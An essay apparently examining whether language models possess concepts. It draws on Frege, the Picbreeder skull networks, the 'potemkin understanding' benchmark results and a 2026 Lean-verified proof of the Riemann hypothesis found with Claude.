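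People's concepts also give them access to other mental systems. Someone who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a door can picture turning it on its side, and someone who thinks about walking across the Golden Gate Bridge may imagine the wind and feel slightly afraid. Shea calls the place where people assemble such situations a "global playground". He argues that language models lack many of the systems people use for these simulations, and that this makes their thinking deeply different from ours. Simulation helps people with the notoriously difficult task of finding what is relevant to a problem without going through everything they know.

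But he doesn't conclude that models lack concepts. He allows narrower and richer definitions of the word, so these links may be important to human thinking without being necessary for having a concept. He also allows that engineers could add some of the missing systems. Claude may already have a partial counterpart of one condition. According to a summary on RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's announcements, researchers at the company found in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath them. Such a workspace would make some features more like the elements of deliberate thought than others, but it would not by itself supply the imagined wind.

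Correct answers are a poor guide to what goes on inside a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example, comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point and outputs the colour there. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred the first network over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second in the ordinary way to draw the same skull. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face.

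The two networks have the same output at every point, so no test of their drawing could distinguish them. But only one has something that corresponds to the mouth. This difference matters if having the concept MOUTH means being able to think of a mouth in a new position, but not if a concept is only an ability to produce the right results.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may leave large language models disorganised too. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a network that draws one picture doesn't need to represent the mouth separately, while a language model has to write about the same things in many different combinations. The features that Claude shares between languages are evidence of better organisation, at least for smallness and opposites. But Lindsey and colleagues could explain only a minority of the cases they tried, so the rest of the model might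 be more like the network trained to draw the skull.

### Your concept and Claude's

Frege argued that a concept can't be an idea in one person's mind, since two people can share a concept but not an idea. His argument applies almost unchanged to features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a direction, which we can write as a list of numbers. Retraining the model from a different random start would almost certainly have produced a different list. Another company's model may need lists of a different length, and your brain contains no such list. So if you and Claude both have the concept GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE, the concept isn't the list.

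A follower of Fodor would answer, as before, that Claude's feature and some state of your brain are tokens of one type. That requires a criterion for when two tokens share a type. The criterion might be that the same things activate them, but this makes it hard to account for Frege's senses, the different ways of thinking of one thing. Suppose a tourist has read that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed today, but doubts that the orange bridge she crossed this morning is closed, because she doesn't realise they are the same bridge. She thinks of the bridge in two ways. Claude's feature responds to both the name and the description, so it corresponds to the bridge and not to either way of thinking of it. Beckmann and Queloz admire the feature for uniting the bridge's appearances, but the better a feature does this, the less it can explain how someone could fail to recognise that two appearances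 are of the same thing.

Claude could still represent the tourist's mistake, because other features respond to the colour, the city and the words of the name. A combination of features would then correspond to one of Frege's senses, and the single feature would correspond to the reference those senses share.

Alternatively, we might match features by their positions among other features, much as Søgaard proposed laying a map of words over a map of colours. Two models could then share a concept even if their lists of numbers had nothing in common. But the positions will never match exactly. Claude has read far more about the bridge than you have and has never stood on it, so the connections will differ. This raises again the problem of how much two thinkers' inferences can differ before they have different concepts.

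It seems better to ask first what the feature is about. Claude learned the bridge's name from people who were talking about that bridge, and training kept the feature because it helped the model continue and answer what they wrote. If this is enough to make the feature about the bridge, a very different feature in another model could be about the same bridge, just as the English "cat" and the French "chat" are about the same animals. Blind and sighted people already share the concept RED, although their brains seem to process it differently, so sharing a concept can't generally require a close internal match. To find out whether Claude shares your concept, a researcher who has found a feature with the right label would therefore still have to test whether Claude applies the concept to the same things you do, and keeps doing so when the question is asked in another form.

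## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

OpenAI's model GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the missing last word of the third line in an ABAB poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o chose "soft", even though it could recognize that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out".

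In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe models that define a concept correctly but misapply it. They call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They hold that no person would give this combination of answers.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports that when seven models were asked to define 32 concepts, 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The concepts included twelve literary techniques, such as the haiku, and nine concepts from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The other eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which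 is persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it.

When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three more tasks. It had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
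| Classify | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because its classification questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gets half of them right. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would mean no better than guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look bigger, but it wrongly halves all three rates, when only the classification rate had been doubled.

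The rates behind these averages vary widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to construct a correct example of any game-theory concept it had defined. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can't infer from these rates how often a model of late 2026 would fail.

### Why exams work for people

An exam covers only a tiny part of what someone could do with a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that teachers can rely on exams because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

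They state the argument using sets. Let X contain every string of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). One interpretation, f\*, is right. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions, S, that only a person with the right interpretation can answer correctly:

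if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose that people only ever interpret LEAP YEAR in one of three ways, and that a model has a fourth interpretation, g:

| Interpretation | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f\*: every fourth year, but century years only if 400 divides them | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f₁: every fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂: every fourth year except century years | 0 | 0 | 1 |
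| g: the model's interpretation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The years 1900 and 2000 are a keystone for people. Anyone with f₁ gets 1900 wrong and anyone with f₂ gets 2000 wrong, so a pupil who gets both right must have f\*, and the teacher needn't ask about 2024. The model also gets both right, perhaps because many texts discuss those two years, but gets 2024 wrong. Its perfect mark shows less than the pupil's because g is not in F_h. The exam would work equally well for models if every function in F_l were also in F_h.

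The model's interpretation resembles Kripke's quus, a function that matches addition on every sum a person has done so far but differs on others. A teacher marking sums doesn't have to rule out quus, because no pupil means it. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes that true, but the teacher can mark the sums without an answer. We would need evidence to say the same of a language model, whose training is unlike a pupil's.

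This part of the argument seems right, and later results support it. Barman and colleagues gave models school problems such as working out a woman's income if she collects *a* eggs, eats *b*, bakes with *c* and sells the rest for *d* dollars each. Two versions of the model Qwen3 scored 91.6% and 90.2% when solving such problems directly. The researchers then had each model write a general formula, here (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and apply it to a different story with the same structure. The larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%, a much wider gap than when they solved the problems directly.

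### People who can recite a definition

It is less clear whether a definition is a keystone for people. According to the LessWrong post, students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. If so, people also commonly define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so nobody knows how often people would do this on them.

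Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make mistakes like the models'. They report, for example, that GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked to suggest a third side for a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2, it gave a wrong answer, though any length between 5 and 9 would have worked. Few people who understood the rule would fail here, but striking examples can't replace a human comparison group.

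People can also use things they can't explain. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people thought they understood zips and bicycles until they had to explain in detail how these work. Most of them could presumably still use a zip. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts an expert who can't explain her own skill with a language model that explains fluently whether or not it has the skill. Burge's patient had the concept ARTHRITIS even though he would have defined it wrongly. Being able to define a concept correctly is therefore not necessary for having it, and it isn't sufficient either if students can learn definitions by heart.

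The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten more questions right. The share that did so rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with four classifications. A model with a 73% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the concept, would get ten in a row right about 4% of the time. The observed 19% suggests that the mistakes were concentrated in certain concepts or certain models. In that case, it would be misleading to say that language models in general either have or lack the concepts they define.

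### Slips and disputed answers

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. We usually call a mistake a slip if the person recognises it and can correct it. By this standard, GPT-4o's use of "soft" looks like a slip, since the model could identify the words as not rhyming.

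Mancoridis and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that the model has conflicting notions of the same thing. To measure this, they had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then classify what they had written in a separate conversation. The classifications contradicted the original labels about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Much of the inconsistency may therefore have come from answering too quickly.

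Models did worse on another test. They wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them. They also wrote versions of their answers with a deliberate, subtle error, and graded both. About 31% of the grades were wrong, and o3-mini did no better than average. In one case, Claude rejected its own correct answer that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins. The researchers call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But a model could miss a planted error, or fail to plant a real one, through a lapse of attention or calculation, without misunderstanding the concept.

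Some tasks also required much more than the concept. For Pareto optimality (an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), a model might have to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of such outcomes and no repeated numbers. One constraint seems impossible to meet, because it required every number in a symmetric game to be different, even across players, and in a symmetric game two players who make the same choice get the same payoff.

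In other tasks, the right answer was a matter of opinion. The examples of psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the researchers took the majority verdict of three psychologists as the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, misclassified only 9% of the game-theory examples, compared with about 24% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not. For the biases, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong 41% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 35%. Careful reasoning helps a model with a calculation, but the model can't use it to work out how most of the psychologists voted.

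People disagree even about everyday concepts. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 give counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, including FRIEND and GAME, and repair the definitions. Five human raters accepted an average of 32% of a sample of 60 counterexamples, whereas the model accepted 60%. But the raters also disagreed with each other, on 22% to 43% of cases depending on the pair. Four of the five denied that children's make-believe without rules is a game, while the model classified it as one. Many competent English speakers would also call it a game, so the model's answer is poor evidence that it lacks the concept GAME.

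In another result from Barman and colleagues, the larger Qwen3 model wrote correct formulas for 191 problems. It then answered 181 of the matching problems correctly when they used ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers made the numbers much harder. Since the formulas hadn't changed, the extra mistakes must have come from applying them. Models can also fail at simpler tasks. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and other recent models on copying strings of a thousand *a*'s and *b*'s, and it would be odd to explain their mistakes by saying they didn't know what copying was.

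But calling every failure a slip would make it impossible to show that a model lacked a concept, so it matters what the failures depend on. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a study in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13% when it was unlikely, even though the same rule decodes both kinds of sentence. People also find familiar sentences easier, but according to the survey, this gap is too large for a system with a robust understanding of the task. Models that reason at length do much better, though the probability of the sentence still affects them.

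### Results from 2026

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined a related failure by testing whether ten models agreed with their own examples of 491 concepts. It found that consistency varied systematically with the model and the type of test. For example, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that all of them applied.

Some differences between producing and judging answers are harmless. A person asked to name a bird may say "robin" and still accept "penguin". *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) works out how producing and judging should be related in a rational agent that prefers some correct answers to others. Training models towards this relation raised the correlation between the answers they produced and the answers they approved by up to 27 percentage points more than the best earlier method did. Training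 can therefore reduce at least part of the inconsistency.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and two other models on documents that give familiar words special meanings, and found nearly the opposite of a potemkin. The models often failed because they lacked the right definition and succeeded once they had it. One model misread a contract until it saw the contract's definition of a term, and then answered correctly. A definition drafted from the document raised the score to 95%, while one that the model wrote from prior knowledge raised it only to 71%. The study doesn't cover rhymes or biases, so it can't show that the earlier failures have disappeared.

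### A proof of 17 million lines

The strongest evidence that a model can apply concepts correctly comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks. Alpöge directed the search, while Claude proposed and developed arguments and did more of the work over time.

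The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, its kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's community certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

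If a model defines a zero-sum game correctly and then gives a bad example, its definition is still correct. A Lean proof, however, fails if any step it relies on misapplies a concept. Claude's proof therefore contains a vast number of correct applications, in combinations that nobody had written down before. Claude could not have looked them up, as Block's machine looks up its replies, and memorised definitions would not have been enough to find them.

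The finished proof doesn't show how often Claude was wrong, since Claude could discard any step the kernel rejected. Alpöge also deserves part of the credit. But the kernel doesn't supply good steps, and blind trial and error would never produce a proof this long, so something in Claude must have been sensitive to which statements follow from which.

Lean's kernel applies the definition of a prime number without error, yet few people would say that it has the concept PRIME. It can't look for a proof, tell which intermediate results would be useful, or explain any of this in English. Claude can do all three. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported another of Claude's results about the zeta function. Claude wrote it up as a paper, which two mathematicians examined, and worked with a colleague of theirs on a version that Lean could check. In this case Claude's explanation matched its application,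 a consistency that the potemkin study found missing in older models.

Some researchers doubt that success in mathematics comes from reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. His group replaced a model's correct written steps with irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal task. This is another reason not to rely on a model's account of how it works, but it is little reason to doubt the Riemann proof, because the proof consists of its steps and a computer has checked them. Claude might still have found those steps in the way Kambhampati suggests, but the more new and correct inferences such a process produces, the less it differs from a grasp of the concepts.

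Mathematical concepts are especially favourable to this conclusion. Nobody can see or touch a prime number, so most of what there is to know about PRIME is what follows from being prime and what being prime follows from. If a concept is an inferential role, it is hard to say what a system that can prove deep theorems about primes would be missing. Searle would say it was missing meaning, but he would say so however well the system applied the concept. Even for people, being able to vouch for a proof is different from having mastered it. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

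A model's success in mathematics is little evidence that it has the concepts RASH, FRIEND or RHYME. No proof checker can certify, in training or afterwards, that spots on a child's chest are a rash or that someone has been a good friend. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. People's abilities are uneven too, and a mathematician who can't tell a rash from a bruise still has the concept PRIME.

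To find out whether a current model has the concept RASH, researchers would have to test it on that concept, for example by asking it to define the word, sort unfamiliar cases, invent a borderline case and say what would change the diagnosis. They would need to give the same tasks to fathers and pharmacists, let both the model and the people check their answers, and exclude cases on which dermatologists disagree. If the model still made mistakes that none of the people made, the potemkin argument would apply to it.
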